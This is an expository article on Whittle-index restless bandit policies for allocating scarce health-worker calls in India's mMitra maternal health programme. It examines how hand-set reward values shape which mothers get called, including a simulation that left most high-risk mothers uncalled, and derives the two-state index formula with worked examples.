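# Hand-Set Rewards in Sequential Allocation Policies and Their Unequal Effects Across Groups

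## The allocation problem and the part the reward plays in it

A sequential allocation policy is a rule for deciding, period after period, who gets a service that is too scarce for everyone who could use it. Researchers have developed such policies for hepatitis treatment in prisons, liver cancer screening, machine repair and anti-poaching patrols. An algorithm can compute such a policy only after someone has set the reward, a set of numbers rating how good each outcome is. Designers often choose these numbers by judgement, usually one pair of values for each group of recipients. The policy then follows from those values and from predictions about how people will behave. It is hard to tell from the values alone who will get the service. Values that look sensible can produce a policy that gives nearly all of it to a few people and leaves out most of the group the designer wanted to help.

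Much of the evidence on this comes from one programme in India. ARMMAN, a maternal and child health non-profit, runs a service named mMitra, which sends pregnant women and new mothers a weekly automated voice message of a minute or two, matched to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective on five years of work with ARMMAN, reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker can bring a mother back. Sometimes she needs encouragement, and sometimes the messages arrive at the wrong time of day.

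There are far too few health workers to phone everyone. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, put the callers at a few tens and the mothers at a few thousand. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, reported 1,000 calls a week against about 20,000 new enrolments a month, which is enough to phone roughly one new mother in five, once. (Every mother gets the automated messages regardless, and any mother can request a call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up. The scarce thing is the call she did not ask for.)

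### The restless bandit

The researchers who work with ARMMAN model this as a restless bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, and each recipient is an "arm" that the planner can choose to pull. The bandit is "restless" because arms change whether or not anyone pulls them. For example, a mother may stop listening, or start again, without any call.

In ARMMAN's model, each arm is in one of two states each week. A mother is engaging (state 1) if she listened to more than 30 seconds of at least one automated message that week, and not engaging (state 0) otherwise. For each arm, the planner chooses whether to call ($a=1$) or not ($a=0$), and the budget $K$ caps the number of calls in a week, so $\sum_i a_{i,t} \le K$.

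The transition probability $P_i(s,a,s')$ is the chance that mother $i$ moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$. In this model, four numbers fully describe a mother. They are her chances of listening next week for each combination of listening or not this week and getting a call or not. Suppose one mother who has stopped listening has a 10% chance of coming back by herself and a 40% chance after a call, while another has a 60% chance by herself and 65% after a call. A call raises the first mother's chance by 30 percentage points and the second's by only 5. These probabilities are unknown when a mother enrols, so the planner has to estimate them from the records of earlier mothers. Those records contain few calls. In the training data for one of the field trials below, only 3% of the weekly transitions followed a call.

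That leaves the reward and the discount factor. The reward value $R_i(s)$ is what the designer credits for one week of arm $i$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the credit for later weeks. The planner wants the largest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(s_{i,t}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Jain and colleagues used, a week of listening a year from now counts about 59% as much as a week of listening today.

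### The Whittle index and top-K selection

Computing the best policy exactly is infeasible for a thousand mothers. With two states each, they have $2^{1000}$ joint states, and they can't be treated as separate problems because they share a limited budget of calls. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a heuristic that evaluates each arm (here, each mother) separately, and it is still the standard method.

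Imagine that someone pays the planner a fixed amount for every week in which she leaves a particular mother uncalled. If the payment is tiny and a call would do this mother a lot of good, the planner should still call. If the payment is huge, she should take the money. Somewhere in between is a payment that makes calling and not calling equally good, and that payment is the mother's Whittle index in her present state. A high index means that the planner would want a lot of compensation for skipping her. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, define the index as the smallest payment that leaves the two choices equal:

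$$W_i(s) = \min \{\, m : Q_i^m(s;0) = Q_i^m(s;1) \,\},$$

where $m$ is the payment, $s$ is the state, and $Q_i^m(s;a)$ is the total discounted value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q_i^m(s;a) = m\mathbf{1}_{a=0} + R_i(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_i(s,a,s')\, \max_{a'} Q_i^m(s';a').$$

The definition assumes indexability, which means that as the payment rises, states may switch from "call" to "don't call" but never back. The reward enters through $R_i(s)$. For a two-state arm, the equations reduce to a formula in which the reward gap, $R_i(1)-R_i(0)$, multiplies everything else.

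Each week the planner computes every mother's index and calls the $K$ mothers with the highest values. This is called hard top-K selection, and it depends only on how the indices rank. If $K=1$ and three mothers have indices of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.05, the first is certain to get the call and the other two have no chance of getting it. Soft top-K selection instead gives every mother a probability that rises with her index, so the same three mothers might have chances of 50%, 46% and 4%.

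Wang and colleagues introduced soft selection in this setting so that they could train a model by gradient descent on the quality of the final decisions. Under hard selection, a small change in an index usually changes no decisions and occasionally flips one, which leaves training without a gradient to follow. Jain and colleagues add that soft selection is closer to how human planners choose, since they choose imperfectly. Their version has a parameter that runs from 0 (hard selection) to 1 (purely random choice), and they got the best results at 0.01.

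### The usual reward

ARMMAN's policies have used the simplest reward available, $R_i(s)=s$, which is 1 for a week in which the mother listened and 0 for a week in which she didn't. The same values apply to every mother.

Many different outcomes count the same under this reward. Hearing thirty-one seconds of one message counts as much as hearing every message to the end. A week of listening counts the same whether the mother has money, schooling and a supportive family or none of these. Because the objective is a sum, one mother who listens for ten weeks adds as much as ten mothers who listen for one week each, ignoring discounting.

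ARMMAN's *Research, Monitoring and Evaluation Model* describes extra support for women at high risk or with the greatest disadvantages, but the binary reward has no term for risk or disadvantage. Jain and colleagues learned from interviews with ARMMAN's staff that the algorithm was giving similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk, even though the low-risk mothers had other people and resources to fall back on. This complaint led to the attempts to change the reward.

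### What policies with this reward achieved

The first large test began on 26 April 2021. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, randomly split 23,003 mothers into three groups of about 7,668 and followed them for seven weeks. In one group, health workers used the Whittle index policy to decide whom to call. In another, they made the same number of calls in order of enrolment date. ARMMAN initiated no calls to the third group.

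The outcome measure was the cumulative engagement drop, which is how far the number of listening mothers had fallen below its starting level, added up over the weeks. The group without calls lost 1,944 mother-weeks of engagement. The index policy prevented the loss of 622 of those mother-weeks, or 32.0% (p = 0.044). Calling in enrolment order prevented the loss of 101, or 5.2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.740). The direct comparison between the two ways of calling favoured the index policy by 28.3%, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098).

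The policy was very selective. Mate and colleagues had sorted mothers into 40 clusters with similar behaviour, and in the first week the index policy drew all its calls from four of them, against 20 for calling in enrolment order. By the end, about 20% of the group had received a call. (Mate and colleagues give an average of 225 calls a week. A later paper from the same collaboration says 125, but seven weeks at 225 comes to 1,575 calls, which fits the 20%.)

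Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, report two less successful follow-up tests, with 44,000 mothers in January 2022 and 15,000 in May 2022. The policy did not prevent a significant number of drops in either test. The researchers attribute the uneven results to the estimates of the transition probabilities, and found that better average accuracy did not reliably produce better results in the field.

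The next trial, reported in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023), compared two ways of making those estimates. Two-stage learning fits the transition probabilities as accurately as possible, then computes indices. Decision-focused learning fits them so that the resulting calls do as much good as possible, even if that makes the probabilities less accurate. The trial assigned 3,000 mothers to each method and 3,000 to no calls, with 300 calls a week per method for six weeks. Decision-focused learning cut engagement drops by 31% (p = 0.024), and two-stage learning cut them by 10% (p = 0.48). Two-stage learning has therefore had one clear success in four field tests, while decision-focused learning clearly succeeded in its only test.

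The standard tests behind all these p-values assume that one person's outcome is independent of the next person's. Top-K selection violates this assumption, because whether a mother gets a call depends on everyone else's index. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, developed methods that allow for the dependence, reanalysed the 9,000-person trial with them, and confirmed its conclusions.

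SAHELI, the system that came out of this work, went into use at ARMMAN in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. A second call three weeks after the first brought back 20% of mothers, compared with 30% for the first, so the team set a gap of 12 weeks between calls to the same person. The 2026 retrospective still gives the reward as $R(s)=s$. It also reports a survey on whether the calls changed mothers' behavior. Mothers selected by the policy and phoned by health workers scored higher on still taking calcium after delivery than comparable mothers who weren't called (0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.041). The evidence of a difference was weaker for iron tablets (p = 0.098).

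So the calls can work, at least with a good enough model. But every one of these trials held the reward fixed and measured success mainly by the outcome being rewarded. A policy could do well on that measure while calling the wrong mothers by ARMMAN's own standards.

### Inequality between groups and within them

The question "Who gets the calls?" has two answers that can differ. For example, a programme with no limit on repeat calls might have eight calls to give out among four mothers. Anita and Bina are at high risk, and Chitra and Deepa are at low risk.

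| Who gets the eight calls | Anita (high) | Bina (high) | Chitra (low) | Deepa (low) | High-risk share of calls | High-risk mothers never called |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Anita and Chitra | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Anita and Bina | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Anita alone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

Between-group inequality is a difference in service between high-risk and low-risk mothers, and within-group inequality is a difference among mothers of the same risk. If Anita and Chitra split the calls, the two groups receive equal service, but half of each group gets nothing. If Anita gets all eight, a report by group would show every call going to high-risk mothers, as a designer who wanted to favour them would hope, but Bina still gets none. The last column gives the never-served share, which is the fraction of a group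 with no chance of service over the whole period.

Published checks tend to look at differences between groups. In the SAHELI deployment paper, Verma and colleagues compared the mothers SAHELI selected with everyone enrolled. Women without formal education made up 5.5% of those selected and 2.8% of those enrolled. For women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month, the figures were almost 40% and about 30%. Both differences are in the direction ARMMAN wanted, although the reward doesn't refer to education or income. But the percentages could be the same whether calls were spread widely among poorer women or went to the same small group of them each time. When Jain and colleagues simulated a hand-set reward meant to favour high-risk mothers, over 60% of those mothers had no chance of ever getting a call.

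## An intuitive reward assignment that left most high-risk mothers without a call

That simulation used records from ARMMAN's 2021 deployment of the index policy in Mumbai, which ran on the usual reward. Jain and colleagues started with 7,668 mothers. ARMMAN doesn't phone mothers who already listen a lot, which left 2,127 eligible for calls. The records cover ten weeks, with 71 calls a week. For each mother, they include whether she listened each week, whether a health worker phoned her, and 13 facts such as her income, education, language, stage of pregnancy and earlier miscarriages.

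(The figure of 7,668 matches the size of each group in the April 2021 field trial, so these are probably the mothers from its index-policy group. The match isn't perfect, since Mate and colleagues reported an average of 225 calls a week over seven weeks.)

Health workers could make 71 calls a week, enough to phone 3.3% of the eligible mothers. Calls are about as scarce in the programme generally. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts ARMMAN's weekly capacity at around 2% of the women it serves.

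At 71 calls a week for ten weeks, there were 710 calls, so at least 1,417 of the 2,127 mothers, about two thirds, never got one during the period on record. There is no direct evidence of how those mothers respond to a call. Jain and colleagues dealt with this as Mate and colleagues had, by grouping mothers with similar listening patterns into clusters and pooling the data within each cluster. A mother's estimated response to a call therefore comes largely from what other mothers did.

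### The risk score and the complaint

ARMMAN sorts mothers by a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point for each of three disadvantages:

$$\text{risk} = \mathbf{1}[\text{education below threshold}] + \mathbf{1}[\text{income below threshold}] + \mathbf{1}[\text{no phone of her own}].$$

ARMMAN chooses the two thresholds. A woman with little schooling and a low income who listens on her husband's phone scores 3, and she would score 2 if she owned the phone. Jain and colleagues describe the score as a measure of the risk of pregnancy complications, but it uses no medical information, even though the records include some medical history. They report that ARMMAN has found the score to correlate highly with eventual health outcomes, but they do not give the size of the correlation.

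A large share of the 2021 calls went to mothers with scores of 0 and 1. This pattern was behind the staff's complaint that risk made little difference to priority. Their objection was that it matters less whether a low-risk mother listens, not that a call fails to get her listening again.

The pattern isn't surprising given who was eligible. Jain and colleagues count scores of 2 and 3 as high risk, which put 597 eligible mothers in the high-risk group and 1,530, or 72%, in the low-risk group. A policy that ignored risk would make about 72% of its calls to low-risk mothers, unless the two groups responded to calls very differently.

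### The assignment and the reasoning behind it

Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether a designer could fix this by choosing better reward values by hand. They tried an assignment that they call intuitive:

| Group | Reward for a week without listening | Reward for a week with listening | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk (score 0 or 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High risk (score 2 or 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

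The planner receives a reward of 0.3 every week for a low-risk mother, whether she listens or not. A call can change whether she listens but not the reward, so the planner gains nothing by calling her. The reward for a high-risk mother is still 1 when she listens and 0 when she doesn't, so getting her to listen is worth as much as before.

The effect on the planner's objective is easy to write down. With 1,530 low-risk mothers, the total reward in week $t$ is

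$$0.3 \times 1{,}530 + (\text{number of high-risk mothers listening in week } t).$$

The first term is 459 every week, whatever the planner does. The planner would therefore make the same calls if 0.3 were replaced with any other number, such as 0 or 5, as long as both states had the same value. The rest is the usual reward applied only to the 597 high-risk mothers.

This is a sound but blunt way to move calls from one group to the other. A woman whose only disadvantage is a low income scores 1, and the planner gets no reward for keeping her listening. If the phone belongs to her husband, she scores 2 and the planner gets the full reward, which is the same for a score of 3.

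### 388 of 597

Jain and colleagues compared this policy with one based on rewards that an algorithm had learned from past allocations, which the researchers had first altered to shift calls towards high-risk mothers. They simulated both policies over 60 runs and looked at each high-risk mother's probability of getting a call. Under the hand-set reward, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers (65%) had a probability of 0%, compared with 7 (about 1%) under the learned rewards.

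Scarcity alone doesn't explain the 65%. With only 710 calls for 2,127 eligible mothers, at least two thirds of them must go without a call in any single run, whatever the policy. But the 388 mothers had no chance of a call in any run. If the planner instead picked 710 mothers at random in each run and called each of them once, every mother would have a one-in-three chance per run. The odds against a particular mother missing out in all 60 runs would be tens of billions to one, so practically nobody would be left at 0%.

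Jain and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the probabilities. If they counted the runs in which each mother got a call, "0%" means no calls in 60 runs, and some of the 388 may have had a small chance of one. A mother with a 1% chance per run would go uncalled in all 60 runs about 55% of the time, and a mother with a 5% chance about 5% of the time. It is therefore safer to read the 388 as mothers with little or no chance of a call. This hardly softens the result, since a mother with a 1% chance of a call in ten weeks will almost certainly not get one.

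The same caution applies to the count of 7, because a mother who got one call in one run out of 60 would count as served. Jain and colleagues describe the calls under the learned rewards as much more evenly spread, but the count alone doesn't establish that.

### Where the calls could have gone

Jain and colleagues don't report how many calls each mother received, but their figures allow an estimate if we assume that this test ran for ten weeks, like their other risk-based simulation on the same data.

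The 710 calls were enough to phone all 597 high-risk mothers once, but only 209 of those mothers had any chance of getting a call. Those 209 would have averaged 3.4 calls each if they received all 710, or 1.7 if half the calls went to low-risk mothers. Some of the 209 may have received calls in only a few runs of the simulation, in which case the others received more than the average.

An average of 3.4 calls per mother would be odd in the real programme. Mate and colleagues write that ARMMAN wanted each mother to receive at most one service call in a set number of weeks, so their system put a mother to "sleep" after a call. The 12-week gap in ARMMAN's later system would rule out a second call in a ten-week period. Under that rule, the 209 mothers could have received at most 209 calls, about three weeks' worth, leaving 501 for other people. The 388 would have been the natural next choice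 if the model predicted that calls would help them at all.

Jain and colleagues don't state whether their simulation enforced a gap. The result suggests it didn't, or that the gap was short. If so, a deployment with a 12-week gap would probably have left far fewer high-risk mothers without a call, which is a reason to be careful about applying the 65% to real deployments.

### A failure inside the favoured group

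These numbers are consistent with the hand-set reward fully succeeding in favouring high-risk mothers as a group. If all 710 calls went to high-risk mothers, a chart of calls by risk score would show the shift that ARMMAN's staff had asked for.

Jain and colleagues found inequality within the high-risk group. They describe the original goal as spreading calls evenly among the mothers who need them most. The hand-set values reflected which mothers need calls most but did not reward spreading the calls evenly, because the objective still only adds up weeks of listening.

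One could argue that if calls bring some mothers back and do nothing for others, spreading them evenly wastes health workers' time, which matters when a programme has only 71 calls a week. This defence depends on how much listening the concentrated calls produced compared with a more even spread. Jain and colleagues report changes in listening for the learned rewards but not for the hand-set ones, so we can't make that comparison from their results.

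The model may also get this wrong. Its transition probabilities don't depend on how many calls a mother has already had, so it assumes a fourth call is as effective as the first. In ARMMAN's experience, a second call soon after the first brought back fewer mothers. If later calls are even less effective, a simulation of repeated calls to the same women will overstate how much the calls help.

The harm from never getting a call is real but limited. Liang and colleagues point out that the live calls contain no vital health information beyond what is in the automated messages, which go to everyone. But a mother who has stopped listening to the messages isn't getting that information, and the purpose of the call is to find out why she stopped. She can request a call, but many high-risk mothers would have to use someone else's phone to do it.

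### Gaps in the comparison

Jain and colleagues give this kind of breakdown for the learned rewards, but they don't report the total calls to each risk group under the hand-set reward. Those totals are the most useful missing numbers because they would let readers replace the range of 1.7 to 3.4 with an actual average and check how completely the assignment shifted calls to high-risk mothers.

They also don't give the share of mothers never served under the original reward of 0 and 1 for everyone. They write that manual reward design "can end up being even more unfair", but without a baseline it isn't clear how much of the unfairness came from the new values. The original policy was already very selective in the 2021 trial, so most high-risk mothers may have had no chance of a call under the old reward either. If so, the hand-set values failed to fix an existing problem rather than creating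 one.

The paper reports only one hand-set assignment. A designer might have given low-risk mothers a small reward gap instead of none, or given a score of 3 more weight than a score of 2. A single test can't show how often sensible-looking values fail like this, or that no hand-set values would have done better.

Finally, the two policies may have picked mothers in different ways. Jain and colleagues use soft top-K selection to learn rewards and generally favour it for this setting, but they don't specify which rule the hand-set simulation used. Soft selection gives every mother at least a tiny probability of a call, so an exact 0% could come only from hard selection, from rounding, or from estimating the probability by counting simulation runs. If the hand-set policy used hard selection and the learned one used soft selection, some of the gap between 388 and 7 would come from the selection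 rule rather than the rewards.

Ties between mothers could also affect who got calls. In Mate and colleagues' system, 40 clusters with two states each gave only 80 possible index values for thousands of mothers. If Jain and colleagues used similar clusters, many high-risk mothers would have had identical indices under the hand-set reward. Choosing among them in list order could leave out the same mothers in every run, while choosing at random would give all of them a chance. Learned rewards can differ from mother to mother, which would break most of these ties. Jain and colleagues released code for their method, but their paper doesn't describe how they handled ties.

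## How reward values become a ranking of people

The Whittle index has an exact one-line formula for a mother modelled with two states. A designer can use it to work out by hand how a pair of reward values will change the ranking, and to see how a reward meant to favour a group can leave some of its members no better off.

Let $p(s,a)$ be the chance that a mother in state $s$ this week listens next week if the planner takes action $a$. The effect of a call, $u(s) = p(s,1) - p(s,0)$, is how much it raises that chance. The reward gap is $D = R(1) - R(0)$. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, state 1 means listening, and action 1 means calling.

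If $D$ is positive, the index in the state where a call has the larger effect is

$$W(s) = \frac{\gamma\, u(s)\, D}{1 - \gamma\,[\,p(1,0) - p(0,0)\,]},$$

and the index in the other state is

$$W(s) = \frac{\gamma\, u(s)\, D}{1 - \gamma\,[\,p(1,1) - p(0,1)\,]}.$$

The two differ only in the denominator. The first uses the mother's chances without calls, and the second uses her chances with them.

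### Proof

Suppose the planner receives a payment $m$ for each week she leaves this mother uncalled. Let $V(s)$ be the most she can expect from the mother, payments included, starting from state $s$. Let $\Delta = V(1) - V(0)$, which is how much more the mother is worth to the planner listening than not listening. The Bellman equations split the value of each action into this week's reward and the discounted value of next week's state:

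$$Q(s;0) = m + R(s) + \gamma\,[\,V(0) + p(s,0)\,\Delta\,],$$
$$Q(s;1) = R(s) + \gamma\,[\,V(0) + p(s,1)\,\Delta\,].$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$Q(s;1) - Q(s;0) = \gamma\, u(s)\, \Delta - m.$$

The planner is therefore indifferent between calling and not calling when $m = \gamma\, u(s)\, \Delta$. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the same condition but don't solve it for $\Delta$. Solving it takes some work because $\Delta$ depends on the payment.

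The next step is to show that $\Delta$ is positive whenever $D$ is. Take whichever action $a$ is best in state 0 and use it in state 1 as well. It may not be the best choice there, so $V(1)$ is at least as large as the result. The payment is the same in both states and cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta \ge D + \gamma\,[\,p(1,a) - p(0,a)\,]\,\Delta.$$

Now suppose $\Delta \le 0$. The bracket is at most 1, so the right-hand side would be at least $D + \gamma\Delta$. Rearranging gives $(1-\gamma)\Delta \ge D > 0$, which contradicts the assumption. So $\Delta > 0$ at every payment.

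Next, choose the payment that makes the planner indifferent in the state with the larger effect. In the other state, $\gamma u(s) \Delta$ is no larger than this payment, so not calling is at least as good as calling. Never calling this mother is then one of the planner's best plans, and she can use it to work out $\Delta$. The payment cancels again:

$$\Delta = D + \gamma\,[\,p(1,0) - p(0,0)\,]\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{D}{1 - \gamma\,[\,p(1,0) - p(0,0)\,]}.$$

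Putting this into $m = \gamma u(s) \Delta$ gives the first formula.

For the second, choose the payment that makes the planner indifferent in the state with the smaller effect. In the other state calling is now at least as good, so calling every week is one of the best plans. The same steps with $p(1,1)$ and $p(0,1)$ give the second formula. (If the two effects are equal, so are the denominators.)

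Wang and colleagues use the same approach for arms with any number of states. Once they know the best action in each state, they can drop the maximisation from the Bellman equations, which leaves linear equations with the index as one of the unknowns.

The proof also shows that this model is indexable. Each state has exactly one payment at which the planner is indifferent. Because $\Delta$ always lies between 0 and $D/(1-\gamma)$, the advantage of calling is positive when the payment is very negative and negative when it is very large. The advantage changes continuously with the payment, so it must switch from positive to negative at the indifference payment. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2020) proves that arms with any number of states are indexable if the discount factor is below 0.5. That condition excludes a weekly call programme with a discount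 factor near 1, but a two-state arm with a reward for each state is indexable without it.

An arm may not be indexable if its reward depends on the action as well as the state. *Indexability of Finite State Restless Multi-Armed Bandit and Rollout Policy* (2023) gives examples in which the reward rises with the state under one action and falls under the other. The paper's conclusion that non-indexability requires this kind of reversal is based on numerical examples, not a proof.

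### What the index measures

In a hypothetical example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $D = 1$, a mother, A, gets no call and has a 20% chance of listening next week if she isn't listening now, and a 70% chance if she is. A call raises these chances to 50% and 80%, so its effect is 0.3 when she isn't listening and 0.1 when she is.

If nobody calls her, being in the listening state this week raises her chance of listening next week by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. This advantage halves each week after that. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, it adds up to $1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots = 1/0.55$, or about 1.82 weeks of listening. A call when she isn't listening raises her chance of listening next week by 0.3, so her index is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 1.82 = 0.491$ weeks.

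When A is already listening, the relevant payment is lower. At that payment the planner would also call her if she stopped, so a lapse does less harm. The advantage of listening is multiplied by 0.3 each week instead of 0.5, so it is worth $1/0.73 = 1.37$ weeks. The index is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1.37 = 0.123$.

*A fast-pivoting algorithm for Whittle's restless bandit index* (2026) describes the index as the marginal productivity of the resource in a given state. In ARMMAN's programme, this is the extra discounted reward from a call.

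The index depends on how long a call's benefit lasts as well as how likely the call is to work. Suppose A's chance of continuing to listen without a call falls from 70% to 60%. Her index when she isn't listening drops from 0.491 to 0.422, because a call now adds fewer weeks of listening. In *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026), where the planner knows only the probability that a patient is following the treatment, the index also falls or stays level as lapses become more likely. But in ARMMAN's model, A's index when she *is* listening rises from 0.123 to 0.247, because a call now prevents more lapses.

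These calculations assume an endless future, but mothers eventually leave the programme. If only next week's listening counted, the sum would have one term and the index would be $\gamma\, u(s)\, D$, which Li and Varakantham's short-horizon calculation confirms. For A, this is 0.27 when she isn't listening, a little over half the long-run figure.

### What a designer can change

The reward enters the formula only through $D$, so its levels don't matter. A flat reward such as 0.3 and 0.3 makes $D = 0$, so the index is zero in both states. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (Gast, Gaujal and Khun, 2022) points out that older definitions of the index are ambiguous when several plans are equally good. With a flat reward and no payment, every plan is equally good. The index is still zero under the paper's stricter definition, because not calling is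 better whenever the payment is positive.

A designer who treats a reward as a statement of how much someone matters may choose rewards that don't change who gets called. For example, she might try to favour high-risk mothers by assigning them a reward of 2 for each week they don't listen and 3 for each week they do, while everyone else gets 0 and 1. The calls would be the same as if everyone got 0 and 1, because high-risk mothers would earn the planner two extra points a week whether or not anyone called them. This would be true even if the planner could compute the exact best policy, since the extra points add the same amount to the objective under every policy.

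The reward gap $D$ multiplies the index, so doubling $D$ doubles a mother's index in both states. If a call has no estimated effect on her, her index is zero whatever the gap. If the estimated effect is negative, which can happen by chance when the data contain few calls, she ranks below people with a flat reward, and a larger gap lowers her index further.

If a whole group shares one positive gap, changing its size multiplies every member's index by the same number, so their order stays the same. A high-risk mother who ranks above another in their present states when the gap is 1 still ranks above her when it is 0.1 or 50. Changing another group's reward doesn't reorder them either, because Gast and colleagues note that an arm's indices don't depend on the other arms.

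A designer with two groups sets four reward values, two for each group, but under hard top-K selection only the ratio of the high-risk group's reward gap to the low-risk group's gap affects who is selected. Raising this ratio moves the high-risk group as a whole up the combined ranking, and lowering it moves the group down. Jain and colleagues tested one extreme, in which the low-risk gap is zero. Their assignment left the high-risk mothers' indices unchanged, so under hard selection the weekly calls would go to the high-risk mothers who already ranked highest that week. A high-risk mother far down that list would gain only if enough calls became available to reach her.

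Soft top-K selection weakens this in one respect, because the spread of the probabilities within a group can change even though their order stays fixed. If the probabilities depend on the differences between indices, multiplying every reward gap by ten makes those differences ten times larger and brings the choice closer to hard selection. A programme can avoid this by rescaling the indices before computing the probabilities.

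The Whittle index keeps this order fixed, but not every good policy does. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review of the field, notes that ranking by index is generally not optimal for restless arms. An optimal policy accounts for how calls to one mother limit calls to others, so it may not keep the same order when a group's gap changes.

More states would also give the designer more freedom. Multiplying all of a group's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them would still leave the group's order unchanged. But three states have two gaps between their rewards, and changing the ratio of those gaps can reorder the members. For example, one mother may move mostly between the worst and middle states, and another between the middle and best. Raising the middle state's reward affects them differently.

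### Three mothers and one call a week

Suppose a health worker can make one call a week and has three mothers on her list. Mothers A (from the earlier example) and B are at high risk, and C is at low risk. The table gives their chances of listening next week and their indices under the usual reward of 0 and 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Mother | Not listening, no call | Listening, no call | Not listening, call | Listening, call | Index when not listening | Index when listening |
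| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (high risk) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.491 | 0.123 |
| B (high risk) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.082 | 0.064 |
| C (low risk) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.352 | 0.116 |

*Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual assumptions for such models, and these numbers satisfy them. A mother is more likely to listen next week if she is listening now, whether or not she gets a call, and a call always raises her chance of listening next week. A and B behave identically without calls, but a call raises A's chance of starting to listen again by 30 percentage points and B's by only 5.

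For all three mothers, a call has a larger effect when they aren't listening, so the first formula applies to that state. For B, the first formula gives $0.9 \times 0.05 / (1 - 0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.045/0.55 = 0.082$, and the second gives $0.9 \times 0.04 / (1 - 0.9 \times 0.49) = 0.036/0.559 = 0.064$. For C, they give $0.225/0.64 = 0.352$ and $0.09/0.775 = 0.116$.

Under the usual reward, A gets the call whenever she isn't listening. If A is listening and C isn't, C gets it, because C's index of 0.352 is higher than A's 0.123. If both are listening, A gets it because her index is slightly higher. B never gets a call, because even her higher index of 0.082 is below the lowest index that A or C can have.

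The four combinations of A's and C's states form a Markov chain, and its long-run frequencies give how often each case arises. In 17.4% of weeks, A is listening and C isn't, so C gets 17.4% of the calls and A gets the rest.

To favour high-risk mothers, the designer now sets both of C's reward values to 0.3. C's indices fall to zero, while A's and B's stay the same.

| Reward | Calls to A | Calls to B | Calls to C | Weeks A listens | Weeks B listens | Weeks C listens |
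| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 for everyone | 82.6% | 0% | 17.4% | 68.9% | 40.0% | 73.9% |
| C's reward flat | 100% | 0% | 0% | 71.4% | 40.0% | 66.7% |

All of C's calls go to A. The high-risk share of calls rises from 82.6% to 100%, as the designer wanted, but half the high-risk group still gets no calls. The change also does little for high-risk listening overall. A gains 2.5 percentage points, while C loses 7.2. A's gain is small because the extra calls reach her when she is already listening and benefits least.

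No other choice of values for the two groups would get B any calls, because A outranks her whatever state either of them is in. If the high-risk gap stays at 1, C gets no calls when her gap is below about 0.35, so rewards of 0 and 0.3 would have the same effect as the flat reward. Between 0.35 and 1.06, A and C share the calls exactly as they do under the usual reward. As C's gap rises further, her share grows, until at about 4.23 she gets every call.

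The result depends on the budget. With two calls a week and the usual reward, A and C would each get a call every week and B would still get none. Flattening C's reward would then give B the second call every week. Under the same reward values, a favoured mother can therefore get no calls with one budget and a call every week with another.

### Giving one mother a larger reward gap

With one call a week, changing the reward can get B a call only if it is set differently for her than for A. If C's reward stays flat and B's gap is multiplied by a weight $w$, her indices become $0.082w$ and $0.064w$, while A's stay at 0.491 and 0.123.

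B starts to get calls when her higher index passes A's lower one, at $w = 0.1233/0.0818 \approx 1.51$. A stops getting them when B's lower index passes A's higher one, at $w = 0.4909/0.0644 \approx 7.62$. The other two comparisons give thresholds of about 1.91 and exactly 6. The threshold of 6 is the ratio of a call's effect on A to its effect on B when they aren't listening, $0.30/0.05$.

| Weight on B's gap | When B gets the call | B's share of calls | Weeks A listens | Weeks B listens |
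| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1.51 | Never | 0% | 71.4% | 40.0% |
| 1.51 to 1.91 | When A is listening and B isn't | 36.3% | 66.2% | 43.6% |
| 1.91 to 6 | When A is listening | 62.5% | 62.5% | 45.7% |
| 6 to 7.62 | Unless B is listening and A isn't | 79.5% | 52.3% | 47.4% |
| Above 7.62 | Always | 100% | 40.0% | 49.0% |

The allocation changes in jumps. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.5 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.5 to 1.52 gives B more than a third of the calls. Any weight between 1.91 and 6 gives the same allocation. A designer who tried 2, 3 and 5 might therefore conclude that the weight hardly matters, while one who tried only 1 and 10 would see B left out at 1 and A left out at 10.

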